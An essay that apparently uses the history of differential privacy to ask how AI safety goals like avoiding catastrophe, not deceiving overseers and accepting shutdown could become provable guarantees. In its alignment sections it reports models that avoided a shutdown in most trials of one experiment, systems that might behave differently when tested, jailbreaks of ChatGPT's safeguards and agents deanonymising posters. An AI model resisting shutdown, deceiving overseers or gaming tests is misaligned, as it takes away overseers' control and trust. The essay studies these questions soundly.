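# Lessons from differential privacy for turning AI safety goals into provable guarantees

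## What do differential privacy and a provable safety guarantee each promise?

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of privacy for statistics and other computations on personal data. An algorithm meets the definition if its output probabilities barely change when one person's data is added, removed or changed. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the idea in 2006. Earlier methods, such as removing names from records, came with no proof that they protected privacy, and they often failed. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since used differential privacy, and NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a relatively mature technology.

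A provable safety guarantee for an AI system would also be a theorem, showing that the system stays within a stated limit on its conduct, given stated assumptions about the system and its surroundings. Nobody has such a theorem for a general-purpose AI system that talks to people, runs code and spends money, partly because nobody has settled what the theorem should state.

### The definition

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper, set out the definition and its most widely used variant. Write M for a randomised algorithm, meaning one that tosses coins as it runs, and D for the dataset it reads. D′ is a neighbouring dataset, which differs from D in one unit of protection, usually one person's record. S is any set of possible outputs, for instance "the published count is above 200". M is differentially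 private if, for every pair of neighbours and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr is the probability over M's own coin tosses only. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. The change is a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718, and this factor is close to 1 + ε when ε is small. D and D′ can swap places, so the bound holds in both directions. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and when δ is zero, it is at most ε.

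Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding the ε bound, and it has to be very small. For example, an algorithm might publish each record in a database of a million people with probability one in a thousand. Adding or removing any one person shifts the output probabilities by at most 0.001, so the algorithm satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. Yet it publishes the full records of about a thousand people every time it runs. Dwork and colleagues use a similar example to reject what they call a "lottery" philosophy, and they want δ to be far below one divided by the number of people in the data.

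Two organisations can quote the same ε but promise different things if they define neighbouring datasets differently. In the 2006 paper, neighbours differ by the replacement of one record, while in the 2017 version they differ by the addition or removal of one. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so a guarantee of ε under the 2017 definition may guarantee only 2ε under the 2006 one.

### Two worked examples

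The oldest differentially private method, randomised response, predates the definition of differential privacy by four decades. A surveyor who wants to know how many people have evaded tax asks each respondent to toss a coin out of sight. If the coin lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. She therefore gives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4.

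A tax evader says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest taxpayer does so with probability 1/4. Each answer is therefore three times as likely from one group as from the other, so e^ε = 3, which gives ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, with δ = 0. A "yes" is some evidence that the person evades tax, but the coin can also lead an honest taxpayer to say "yes".

The surveyor can still learn about the group. If a share p of respondents evade tax, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 40% "yes" answers suggests that 30% evade tax. The coin flips make this estimate less accurate. With 1,000 respondents, the flips alone add an error with a standard deviation of about 27 people to the estimated number of evaders.

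A trusted data holder who collects the true answers can do much better by adding noise once, to the total. The amount of noise needed depends on the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one unit's data can change the true answer. The sensitivity is 1 for a count and 100 for a sum of ages, each capped at 100. Dwork and colleagues prove that noise from a Laplace distribution is enough if its scale λ equals the sensitivity divided by ε. This distribution is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero, and its density at y is (1/2λ)·e^(−|y|/λ).

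For a count with ε = 0.5, the noise has scale 1/0.5 = 2. Suppose the true count is 201 with Alice in the data and 200 without her, and the data holder publishes 203. The probability density at 203 is about 0.092 with Alice and 0.056 without her, a ratio of e^0.5, or about 1.65. Published values between 200 and 201 give a smaller ratio, and no value gives a larger one, because moving the centre of the distribution by 1 changes the density at any point by at most that factor. The published count falls within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time, however large the dataset is, because the noise doesn't depend on the dataset's size.

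At ε = ln 3, the value used in the coin-toss survey, the Laplace noise would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 people, compared with 27 for the survey. This improvement requires respondents to hand over their true answers.

### What the promise is worth to one person

Suppose Alice fears that taking part in a medical study will lead an insurer to refuse her, and that the chance of refusal would be 1% if she stayed out. If the researchers publish only differentially private results with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the chance if she takes part is at most 1% × e^0.1, or about 1.1%. With ε = ln 3, it could reach 3%. The bound covers any event that follows from the published results, including events nobody has thought of, because the insurer works only from those results and not from the data. This is called post-processing, and it cannot weaken the guarantee.

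This is a relative guarantee. It compares the world with Alice's data to the world without it, and does not measure how good either is. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, everyone knows that Alice smokes. A study finds that smoking goes with lung disease, and an observer concludes that Alice is at high risk. Differential privacy does not prevent this, since the observer would have concluded the same if Alice had not taken part in the study. The inequality also does not promise that re-identifying a person in the data will be impossible. NIST notes that a software vendor may promise this, and it published guidelines for evaluating such claims.

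Within its limits, the guarantee is strong. It holds even against an observer who already knows every record but Alice's. Suppose this observer runs a statistical test for whether she is in the data. If the test wrongly flags absent people 5% of the time, then at ε = 0.1 it correctly flags present people at most 5.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Setting ε to zero would make the statistics useless. With 1,000 people and an ε of 0.00001 for replacing one record, replacing every record changes any output's probability by at most about 1%, so the output would look nearly the same for a healthy population and a sick one. Learning anything from the data requires some leakage, which adds up with repeated releases. How much to allow is a policy choice.

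### What a proof about an AI system needs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety guarantee into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions change its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least gives a sound upper bound on the probability that it does not.

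Differential privacy has a simple version of each of these parts. Its specification is the inequality, its model is the algorithm and its coin tosses, and the proof for a noisy count takes a few lines. The model doesn't have to describe the attacker or predict what other data will leak later, because the inequality compares two runs of the same algorithm and holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. At the top level, no world model is needed because the specification is true in every possible world. Differential privacy comes close to that level, provided the code is correct and the coin tosses are fair.

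By contrast, a safety proof for an AI system that acts in the world needs a model of people and events, because whether a piece of advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next. Any error in the model carries over to the guarantee. Engineers write such models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write accurate enough models by hand for human users or the world economy.

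Proving a safety guarantee is also difficult. Großmann (2026) collects the known limits in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Deciding whether a simple feed-forward neural network has a given non-trivial alignment property over all its inputs is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. For architectures that can run any program, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no method works in every case. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states that no general verifier can be infallible, complete and tractable at once.

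These theorems apply to a universal checker, one that must judge any system it is given. They leave room for proofs about restricted systems, which Großmann grants may be easy to verify. Differential privacy is also a non-trivial property of programs, so no procedure can decide for every program whether it holds. This has hardly mattered, because designers start with components that already have proofs, such as Laplace noise, and build from those. It is still unknown whether anyone can build a capable AI system this way, since current ones come out of training as billions of numbers without a proof of safety.

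Developers rely on testing instead. They train a model to avoid bad behaviour, hire people to provoke it, and fix the problems they find. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. Even a test without failures provides limited evidence. If a car drives a million miles without a failure, its true failure rate could still be three per million miles, and that inference assumes that conditions such as the roads and other drivers stay the same. An AI system that can tell a test from real use violates this assumption, because it can behave differently in each.

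*Formal Raising* (2026) contrasts training that can leave a non-zero chance of the unwanted behaviour with a formal invariant, a condition that the system must never violate within the model. Differential privacy offers a middle option. It allows bad outcomes some probability but proves a limit on how much one person's data can increase it. This kind of guarantee is probably worth considering for AI, since it is hard to guarantee that a system that learned its behaviour from examples will never do something.

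### Three alignment properties that lack a definition

AI safety falls furthest short of differential privacy in specifying what is to be proved. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) counts a system as aligned when it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, and as safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. These are sensible working definitions, but no one can prove a theorem about "trying" or "undesirable" as they stand. Narrower alignment properties look more promising, such as taking no catastrophic action, not deceiving overseers, and accepting correction and shutdown.

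A guarantee of **no catastrophic action** is hard to specify because "catastrophic" is hard to define and actions are hard to link to outcomes. Großmann imagines an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. By the standards of 2000, it did well. If Transformers contributed to a disaster decades later, the system would fail a test based on eventual consequences. He would judge the system on what was knowable at the time, as negligence law judges people. This is surely right, but it requires the specification to describe what was knowable. In another of his examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds, and a new pathogen then appears that relies on nearly the same binding, which leaves it unclear whether the help was harmful. A usable specification would have to list the outcomes that count, set a time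 limit and define when an action causes an outcome. Measurable stand-ins for harm are easier to write down, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in that tracks harm well in ordinary use can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for it.

**No deception of overseers.** Formal definitions of deception differ. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) requires intent. Under its definition, one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the proposition, and the deceiver does not share that belief. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, do not require intent. They call a signal deceptive if the receiver forms a belief at odds with the sender's own and acts reasonably on it, and if the action benefits or could benefit the sender. Nayebi (2025), in *Core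 Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a simpler truthfulness rule, which requires every sentence the system utters to be true of both the actual state of the world and what the system has observed.

Ordinary cases show how the three definitions differ. An honest mistake about something the system could not see breaks Nayebi's rule but is not deception under the other two. A true but carefully selected set of facts passes Nayebi's rule, as does saying nothing, though either could badly mislead an overseer. A chatbot whose flattery happens to win it good ratings may deceive under the functional definition without intending anything. The functional definition still depends on what the sender believes, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a black-box model.

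**Acceptance of correction and shutdown** is the property with the most formal work behind it, but researchers still define it in several ways. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) compares some of them. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues asked for systems that tolerate or assist attempts to alter them or turn them off, do not deceive or manipulate their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' control as the system evolves. Elliott Thornley's narrower 2024 version requires an agent to shut down when someone presses a button, not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad requires shutdown only in stated circumstances, and he drops the ban on an agent causing its own shutdown, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe ought perhaps to ask for the button to be pressed.

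Nayebi proves that an agent with a particular ranking of goals always defers to the human in a one-round game, where it can act at once, wait for the human's decision or switch itself off. The agent's top-ranked goal penalises switching off just as much as acting without permission. So the theorem guarantees behaviour that is required under one reading of the property but sometimes undesirable under another. Nayebi also proves that an agent can defer to humans without benefiting them, and vice versa.

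The same ambiguity arises in experiments. Thorastad discusses a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that the next request would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. But the models had been told to finish the task, and when researchers at Google DeepMind explained how to comply, the avoidance disappeared in the three models they tried. One can read the first result as resistance to shutdown or as diligence in finishing the task, and without an agreed specification, researchers cannot use the numbers to decide which reading is right.

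### Four marks of a strong guarantee

Privacy, too, was once a widely discussed goal without provable guarantees. Criteria from outside both fields can help judge how far AI safety has moved toward such guarantees. In the March 2026 lecture *Pinky Promise or Ironclad*, Sebastian Szyller, who works on machine learning security at Aalto University, said that a strong guarantee should be composable, quantifiable, verifiable and auditable (Szyller, 2026). Szyller repeated the list at KTH in Stockholm that April, calling differential privacy and cryptography "gold standards".

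| Mark | Meaning | In differential privacy | For an alignment property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composable | Guarantees stack across a whole pipeline | The ε values of separate releases add up to a valid total | Bounds on single actions or systems yield a bound on many |
| Quantifiable | Designers can tune the guarantee to a chosen level | ε and δ | A number for how far conduct may fall short |
| Verifiable | The guarantee has a formal definition | The inequality | An exact meaning for "catastrophic", "deceive" or "accept shutdown" |
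| Auditable | People can check that it holds | Public proofs, plus tests that expose faulty code | Checks that do not rest on trust in the developer |

"Verifiable" is used here in the narrow sense that there is a definition to verify against. Szyller himself stresses that a failed attack in an audit doesn't prove a bound, because a better attacker may succeed later.

The list does not include usefulness, which needs separate attention. Szyller jokingly places "never doing anything" next to cryptography at the strong end of his scale of guarantees, and he is right that doing nothing gives a strong guarantee. A program that prints the same number whatever data it reads is differentially private with ε = 0, and an AI system that nobody switches on will not deceive anyone. Thornley and Thorstad both rule out such useless systems with their last condition, that the agent should otherwise pursue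 its goals competently.

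## How did a vague wish for privacy become a mathematical definition?

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius wrote that a disclosure occurs when published statistics let someone determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could have without those statistics. Computer scientists later read this as a goal that access to a database should teach nobody anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Nobody proved that useful statistics can't meet this goal until almost thirty years after Dalenius's definition.

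Dalenius half expected this. Nissim and Wood (2018) note in *Is privacy privacy?* that he advised from the start against trying to eliminate disclosure, because doing so might require "elimination of statistics". That left the problem of limiting disclosure, and for decades data holders mostly relied on techniques that seemed sensible.

### Removing names

The obvious way to protect privacy was to delete names, addresses and identification numbers. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched hospital records without these details to voter registration records. Both listed birth date, sex and ZIP code (the US postcode), and she used the combination to identify the health records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts.

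A rough calculation shows why ZIP code, birth date and sex are enough to single out most people. A ZIP code might have 10,000 residents, while 80 years of birth dates and two sexes make about 58,000 combinations. If each resident had a random combination, about 84% would share it with nobody else in the ZIP code.

Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity. The data holder coarsens the identifying details, for instance by turning ages into ranges, until every record shares those details with at least k − 1 others. This blocks the match with the voter register, but if four men in their thirties share a group and all four have HIV, anyone who knows that a neighbour is in the group learns his diagnosis. A later variant, l-diversity, requires varied diagnoses within each group. But suppose Alice visits two hospitals for the same illness, and each publishes such a table. If her group in the first table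 lists flu, asthma, lupus and an ulcer, and her group in the second lists lupus, diabetes, migraine and gout, anyone who knows she is in both groups for the same illness can tell that it is lupus.

Nissim and Wood trace these failures to the kind of definition used. K-anonymity and its variants specify how a published table should look but don't limit what a reader can infer from it, so each new attack led to a new patch.

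Attempts to separate identifying details from harmless ones also failed. In 2006 Netflix published film ratings by nearly half a million subscribers, with numbers in place of names. Nobody had thought of film ratings as identifying, but Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of the records to public reviews on IMDb. Nissim and Wood conclude from such attacks that three or four data points can be enough to identify a person, and that removing everything identifying would leave the data almost worthless for analysis.

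### How approximate counts can give everyone away

A more cautious data holder might publish only totals, not individual records, and make the totals slightly wrong on purpose. In 2003, Dinur and Nissim proved in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* that such totals can still reveal almost everything.

Suppose a hospital has data on 100 patients, and each has one secret bit, 1 for HIV-positive and 0 for negative. An attacker already knows everything else about them, such as their ages and addresses. She can use what she knows to pick out any group of patients and ask how many of them are HIV-positive. The hospital answers every question with an error of at most 5.

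The attacker asks about every possible group of patients. She then looks for a list of 100 guessed bits that fits all the answers to within 5. At least one such list exists, because the true one fits.

If a list is wrong about 21 patients, at least 11 of the mistakes go in the same direction. Suppose it marks 11 positive patients as negative. One of her questions covered exactly those 11. The true answer was 11, so the hospital must have answered at least 6, but the list implies an answer of 0. These differ by more than 5, so she rejects the list. She doesn't need to know which question rules it out, because she asked them all. Any list she doesn't reject is right about at least 80 patients, whereas tossing coins would get about 50 right.

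In general, if each answer's error is at most a fraction α of the n people in the data, the attacker gets at most 4αn secrets wrong. But the attack takes 2ⁿ questions, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 patients.

Dinur and Nissim's second attack is practical, but it needs more accurate answers. The attacker asks a number of random questions proportional to n, then uses linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation method, to find a list of secrets that fits the answers. If a guessed list is wrong about m people, a random question covers about half of them, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. The count from the guessed list still typically differs from the true count by at least about √m, so answers with errors well below √m rule out the guess. The attack therefore recovers nearly all the secrets when the errors are well below √n. With a million people, √n is 1,000, so an error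 of 100 in each count, or 0.01% of the dataset, would be far too small to protect the secrets.

This is consistent with the earlier example, in which noise of scale 2 protected a count regardless of the dataset's size, because that example involved only one count and the attack uses many.

The result was much more general than Sweeney's, since it ruled out every method of adding noise that leaves enough answers this accurate. It also defined failure in a way people could accept even if they disagreed about what privacy means, since a system that lets a stranger rebuild most of the database is not private. Cohen, Nikolov, Schutzman and colleagues (2020) report in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* that some of them carried out such attacks on Diffix, a commercial system built to prevent reconstruction with less noise. The US Census Bureau later adopted differential privacy partly because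 of a reconstruction experiment on its own data.

Blocking reconstruction does not by itself protect privacy. Cohen and colleagues describe a data holder who throws away a random half of the records and answers questions from the rest. No attacker can recover much more than 75% of the secrets, because she can only guess the discarded half. Yet the answers may expose every person in the half that remains. Researchers therefore knew that reconstruction was a clear privacy failure, but they still had no definition of what it meant to protect privacy.

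### The proof that Dalenius's goal is impossible

Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, announced a proof that adding noise can't achieve what Dalenius described, however much is added or how cleverly. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, gave the full argument.

They illustrate it with an example in which Terry Gross, an American radio host, regards her exact height as private. An attacker knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, but he can infer little from this alone. Once a statistical office publishes the average heights of women by nationality, he can work out her height, even if the office has no data on her.

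The general proof needs four premises:

1. The release is useful. It teaches readers something about the data that they could not have predicted.
2. The data nearly always contain some secret whose exposure would count as a breach.
3. The release by itself, without outside knowledge, almost never allows a breach.
4. An attacker may have outside knowledge, including a hint from someone who has seen the data.

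The proof then constructs a hint that reveals the secret only when combined with the release. Suppose the secret is a single bit, whether Gross has a certain illness, and the release will show whether the average Lithuanian woman is taller than 166 cm, which beforehand is as likely as not. Someone who knows the data gives the attacker whichever of two hints is true: "Gross is ill if the average is above 166 cm and healthy otherwise", or the reverse. The attacker learns nothing about her health from the hint until the release is published, and then he knows for certain whether she is ill.

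For longer secrets, Dwork and Naor distil a nearly random string of bits from what the release teaches and use it to encrypt the secret. The encrypted secret is the hint, and the release supplies the key. The attacker's chance of a breach is then higher than that of someone with only the hint by at least

1 − (γ + μ + η + 2^(−ℓ))

where ℓ is the secret's length in bits, γ is the chance that the data contain no such secret, μ is the chance of a breach from the release without a hint, and η is a small error from the distilling step. If γ, μ and η are each 0.01 and the secret is 20 bits long, the gap is about 0.97. Adding noise does not help. As long as the noisy release stays close enough to the truth to be useful, the attacker can use error correction to recover the same key.

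Dwork and Naor concede that this attacker is "arguably contrived", but Nissim and Wood give a realistic example. A study finds a strong correlation between drinking wine and kidney disease among 60-year-old women. Anyone who knows that Gertrude is 60 and drinks wine regularly can now better estimate how likely she is to have kidney disease. By Dalenius's standard this is a disclosure, and so is almost any finding that applies to people outside the study.

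One of the premises had to be dropped. Without the first, there are no useful statistics. Dropping the fourth means assuming that attackers know little, which is the mistake that let the hospital records expose Governor Weld. Encryption can meet semantic security, a standard very similar to Dalenius's, because the intended recipient has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. With published statistics, however, the reader and the attacker can be the same person.

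### The retreat to a relative promise

The height example also suggests a solution. Gross's height leaks whether or not she is in the database, so she could not have protected herself by staying out of it. Dwork and Naor credit Dwork and McSherry with the decision to promise only that one person's participation makes little difference to the consequences of a release, instead of promising that a release will have no bad consequences. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith's 2006 paper expressed this idea as the inequality with ε.

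Dalenius compared a reader who has the statistics with one who doesn't, whereas differential privacy compares two readers who both have statistics, one set computed with Alice's data and the other without. Both readers learn the same things about people in general, so that knowledge doesn't affect the comparison. They also have the same outside knowledge, so nobody has to guess what it is.

The comparison also matches a decision Alice actually faces, whether to take part. This is probably a large part of why people accept a relative promise here.

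The definition excludes some real harms. If an insurer charges Alice more because she smokes and a study links smoking to cancer, differential privacy doesn't count her loss as a loss of privacy. This exclusion is deliberate, because a definition that forbade the inference would also forbid the study, and medical statistics are meant to produce such findings. Nissim and Wood describe this as the distinction between information *about* a person and information *specific to* a person, which nobody could infer unless the analysis used her data.

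Differential privacy protects people less than it seems to when their records resemble each other. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2024), in *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?*, calculate how much a release can change an attacker's belief about Alice's record. If he already knows every other record, the probability he gives to any value of hers can rise by a factor of at most e^ε. If he doesn't, and the records depend on one another, the factor can be as high as e^(nε), where n is the number of records. Suppose a study consists of ten relatives who either all carry a gene or all lack it. With ε = 0.1, his belief can change by a factor of up to about 2.7 rather than 1.1. The inequality that defines differential privacy still holds, because it only limits what Alice's own record adds to the rest.

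### Is this what people mean by privacy?

Many people would say that differential privacy doesn't capture privacy, or captures only a small part of it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information. In Nissim and Wood's example, a doctor respects the norms of the setting when she tells a patient's insurer about the patient's condition, but breaks them if she tells the patient's employer. The inequality that defines differential privacy doesn't distinguish between these disclosures. Nissim and Wood also note that some laws could require more than differential privacy provides. The statute that governs the US census prohibits publications that allow anyone to identify the data an individual supplied, and a strict reading would forbid any leakage and therefore any statistics.

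In *Between Privacy and Utility*, Seeman and Susser (2024) worry that the definition encourages people to overlook some privacy concerns. They imagine a hospital that promises patients with a rare genetic disease that a differentially private study won't reveal who is ill. A life insurer combines the published results with consumer spending data, identifies likely patients and raises their rates. The patients feel betrayed. The company that ran the system replies that it worked as intended, since the insurer could have made similar inferences without the study. Both have a point, but Seeman and Susser object that the mathematics makes the company's point much easier to state. The definition also applies only to data someone has already collected, so it doesn't address whether they should have collected it.

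Their other main concern is that a person can be harmed for resembling other people, which protecting each individual record does not prevent. American Express, for example, cut one customer's credit limit because his shopping resembled that of people who had failed to pay their bills.

Defenders of differential privacy reply that nobody designed it for these jobs. Dwork writes in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that people usually associate a loss of privacy with a failure to control who gets information, where it flows or what it is used for. Differential privacy deals with a problem that remains even when a data holder controls all of these. Dwork, Naor, Nissim, Smith and others also signed a 2021 statement titled *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Ullman 2021). *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* gives the example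 of someone who guesses that each person belongs to the majority race of their census block. The guess will often be right, but it is "not an attack at all", because the Census Bureau intends people to be able to learn a block's majority race.

The defenders are right about inference, because after Dwork and Naor's proof, anyone who wants a definition that also rules out the insurer's reasoning about smokers has to say which statistics they would give up. But the word "privacy" does suggest more than the inequality guarantees, as the critics say, and a hospital that uses it without explanation will mislead its patients.

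Language models raise a harder objection, which this reply doesn't answer. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) imagine that Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob then tells Charlie. If a developer trains a model on everyone's messages, with a guarantee that covers all the messages any one person has written, the guarantee does little for Alice's secret, because removing her messages would leave the divorce in Bob's. The divorce is a fact about one woman, not a statistical inference about a population. Treating whole conversations as the unit of protection doesn't solve the problem either, because the secret also appears in Bob's conversation with Charlie, which Alice isn't part of.

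The guarantee also weakens quickly as more people share a secret. If k people's messages contain it, the bound becomes e^(kε). More than 300 journalists worked in secret on the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for over a year before publication. With ε = 0.1 and 300 people, the bound is a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. Yet a secret known to 300 people can be as sensitive as a secret known to one. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that real leakage is often lower than the provable limit, and that training with differential privacy is better for users than training without it. But they conclude that developers should train language models on text that people intended for public use.

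Even that would leave out some of what a capable model can do. The blogger isaacyclai cites a 2026 finding by Lermen and colleagues that AI agents can identify who wrote anonymous posts by matching profiles across sites such as Reddit and LinkedIn. A model trained with perfect differential privacy could do this too, because it would use its skills rather than its memory of anyone's data.

### What the same steps would take in alignment

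An alignment goal could follow a similar path, starting with attacks on weak definitions. Getting one chatbot to misbehave is like finding Governor Weld's records, because the developer can patch the problem and carry on. An attack on a definition shows that a system can satisfy it and still fail badly. Nayebi's truthfulness rule is open to such an attack because it permits selective reporting. If ten facts favour a plan and ten count against it, a system can obey the rule and still steer an overseer either way by choosing which ones to report. To match Dinur and Nissim, researchers would also need to describe an outcome that everyone would call a failure, such as an overseer making worse decisions with the system than without it.

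A proof that the absolute goal fails would show which part of the goal to give up. For AI, an absolute goal might be that no output of a system ever contributes to a catastrophe. But a saboteur could wire a bomb to explode if a useful weather forecasting system predicts rain. This saboteur is as contrived as Dwork and Naor's attacker, but he seems enough to rule out the goal for any system whose outputs people can't predict. The undecidability results that Großmann collects show something different, that no checker can recognise every aligned system. They leave open whether a system can be both aligned and useful.

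Some absolute goals may be achievable. Encryption meets the kind of absolute standard that statistics cannot, because the two settings differ in a specific way. If accepting shutdown is more like encryption in this respect, as it might be, settling for a weaker guarantee would be a mistake. Researchers would have to investigate each property separately.

Where the absolute goal fails, a relative one needs **a comparison case that people accept**. The goal might be that catastrophe is hardly more likely than if people did the same work without the system, or that an overseer's beliefs are hardly less accurate than if the system had told her nothing. Defining safe behaviour by comparison with a trusted baseline is a research programme of its own, and it may lack two advantages that privacy had. The comparison case for privacy was easy to write down, since it is the same dataset without one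 record. Alice could also choose it by declining to take part. Nobody can opt out of a world where other people run powerful AI systems, so individual consent can't make the comparison acceptable. The comparison case might also be dangerous itself, for example if less careful developers would build the same thing, and a promise to make matters hardly any worse would then be worth little.

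## Why does the privacy guarantee hold up under repeated use?

Data holders rarely publish only one statistic. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) describes an employer who pays for staff health care and can see how many employees are receiving prenatal care. If the total rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that she is pregnant, even though each total looks harmless on its own.

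Differential privacy limits this kind of damage. Several properties of the definition explain why, and each has a proof short enough to sketch here.

### Post-processing

Suppose someone takes the output of a differentially private algorithm M and applies a function g to it, perhaps to round a count or to combine it with a voter register. The new result falls in a set S exactly when the original output falls in the set T of values that g sends into S. The definition covers every set of outputs, including T, so

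Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

If g is randomized, the argument holds for each possible outcome of its random choices, and therefore for the average over them. Dwork calls the guarantee "future-proof" because using faster computers or later leaks only amounts to choosing a more elaborate g.

The proof holds only if g does not use the original data. If a data holder keeps redrawing the noise until the noisy count is within 1 of the true count, they have used the data again, and the guarantee no longer applies.

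### Protection whatever the attacker knows

An attacker starts with a probability for each possible dataset. When he sees an output, he uses Bayes' rule to multiply each dataset's probability by the chance that it would have produced that output. If the algorithm had run on the same data without Alice's record and produced the same output, each multiplier would differ from the real one by a factor of at most e^ε. The odds he gives to any statement about Alice therefore differ between the two cases by a factor of at most e^(2ε), with one factor of e^ε from the datasets that make the statement true and one from those that make it false. For example, if he would have put the chance that she is ill at 20% without her record, then at ε = 0.1 he puts it at no more than about 23% with it.

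This argument does not depend on the attacker's starting belief. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies such results to the 2020 US census, assumes only that this belief is independent of the algorithm's random numbers, so the records can depend on each other in any way.

That is consistent with the earlier example of ten relatives who all carry a gene or all lack it, where a study at ε = 0.1 could change an attacker's belief by a factor of 2.7. That factor compares his belief before and after the study, and the other nine relatives' records would have changed it nearly as much without Alice's. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, nobody can separate what an attacker learns about the population from what he learns through one person's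 inclusion.

When δ is above zero, the protection also depends on how small δ is. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) proves a meaningful guarantee against arbitrary outside knowledge if δ is below about ε²/n, where n is the number of records. For a million records and ε = 0.1, that limit is about 10⁻⁸.

### Group privacy

If two datasets differ in k people's records, changing one person's record at a time turns the first into the second in k steps. Each step changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so k steps change it by a factor of at most e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, the bound for a household of five is e^0.5, or about 1.65.

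Delta grows faster, because each step adds δ and also multiplies the total so far by e^ε. After k steps, the total is δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). This is about 6δ for the household but about 209,000δ for 100 people, so with δ = 10⁻⁵ the bound for 100 people exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The guarantee has to weaken in this way for the statistics to be useful, for the same reason that ε has to be above zero.

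### Basic composition

Suppose a data holder runs two algorithms on the same data, with parameters ε₁ and ε₂ and δ = 0, and draws the noise for each independently. The chance of seeing the pair of outputs y₁ and y₂ is the product of the separate chances. The ratio between neighbouring datasets is therefore also a product:

(Pr[M₁(D) = y₁] / Pr[M₁(D′) = y₁]) × (Pr[M₂(D) = y₂] / Pr[M₂(D′) = y₂]) ≤ e^(ε₁) × e^(ε₂) = e^(ε₁+ε₂)

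The privacy losses add, so running k algorithms with the same ε gives a total loss of at most kε. If each algorithm also has the same δ, the δs add up to kδ.

In the employer's case, suppose the insurer adds fresh Laplace noise of scale 2 to each day's count, which gives ε = 0.5 per count. The noise in the difference between two days' counts then has a standard deviation of 4, which hides a rise of 1 quite well.

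The rule still holds if an analyst chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. Smith (2025) explains in the lecture notes *Advanced Composition* that the ratio at every step compares the same algorithm on two datasets, given the same earlier answers, so it doesn't matter how the analyst picked the algorithm.

Data holders don't have to coordinate either. When Alice's two hospitals each published a table that looked safe, the overlap revealed that she had lupus. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) showed that k-anonymity and its variants are vulnerable to such attacks. If each hospital had instead published differentially private statistics with ε = 0.1, Alice's total privacy loss from the two releases would have been at most 0.2, even if neither hospital knew about the other.

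### Advanced composition

Adding up the worst-case privacy loss from each release often overstates the total. In the earlier example, the count is 201 with Alice and 200 without her, and it is published with ε = 0.5. If Alice is in the data, the noise is equally likely to produce 203 or 199. An output of 203 is evidence that she is in the data and has a privacy loss of +0.5, while 199 is evidence that she is not and has a loss of −0.5. Over many releases, these positive and negative losses partly cancel.

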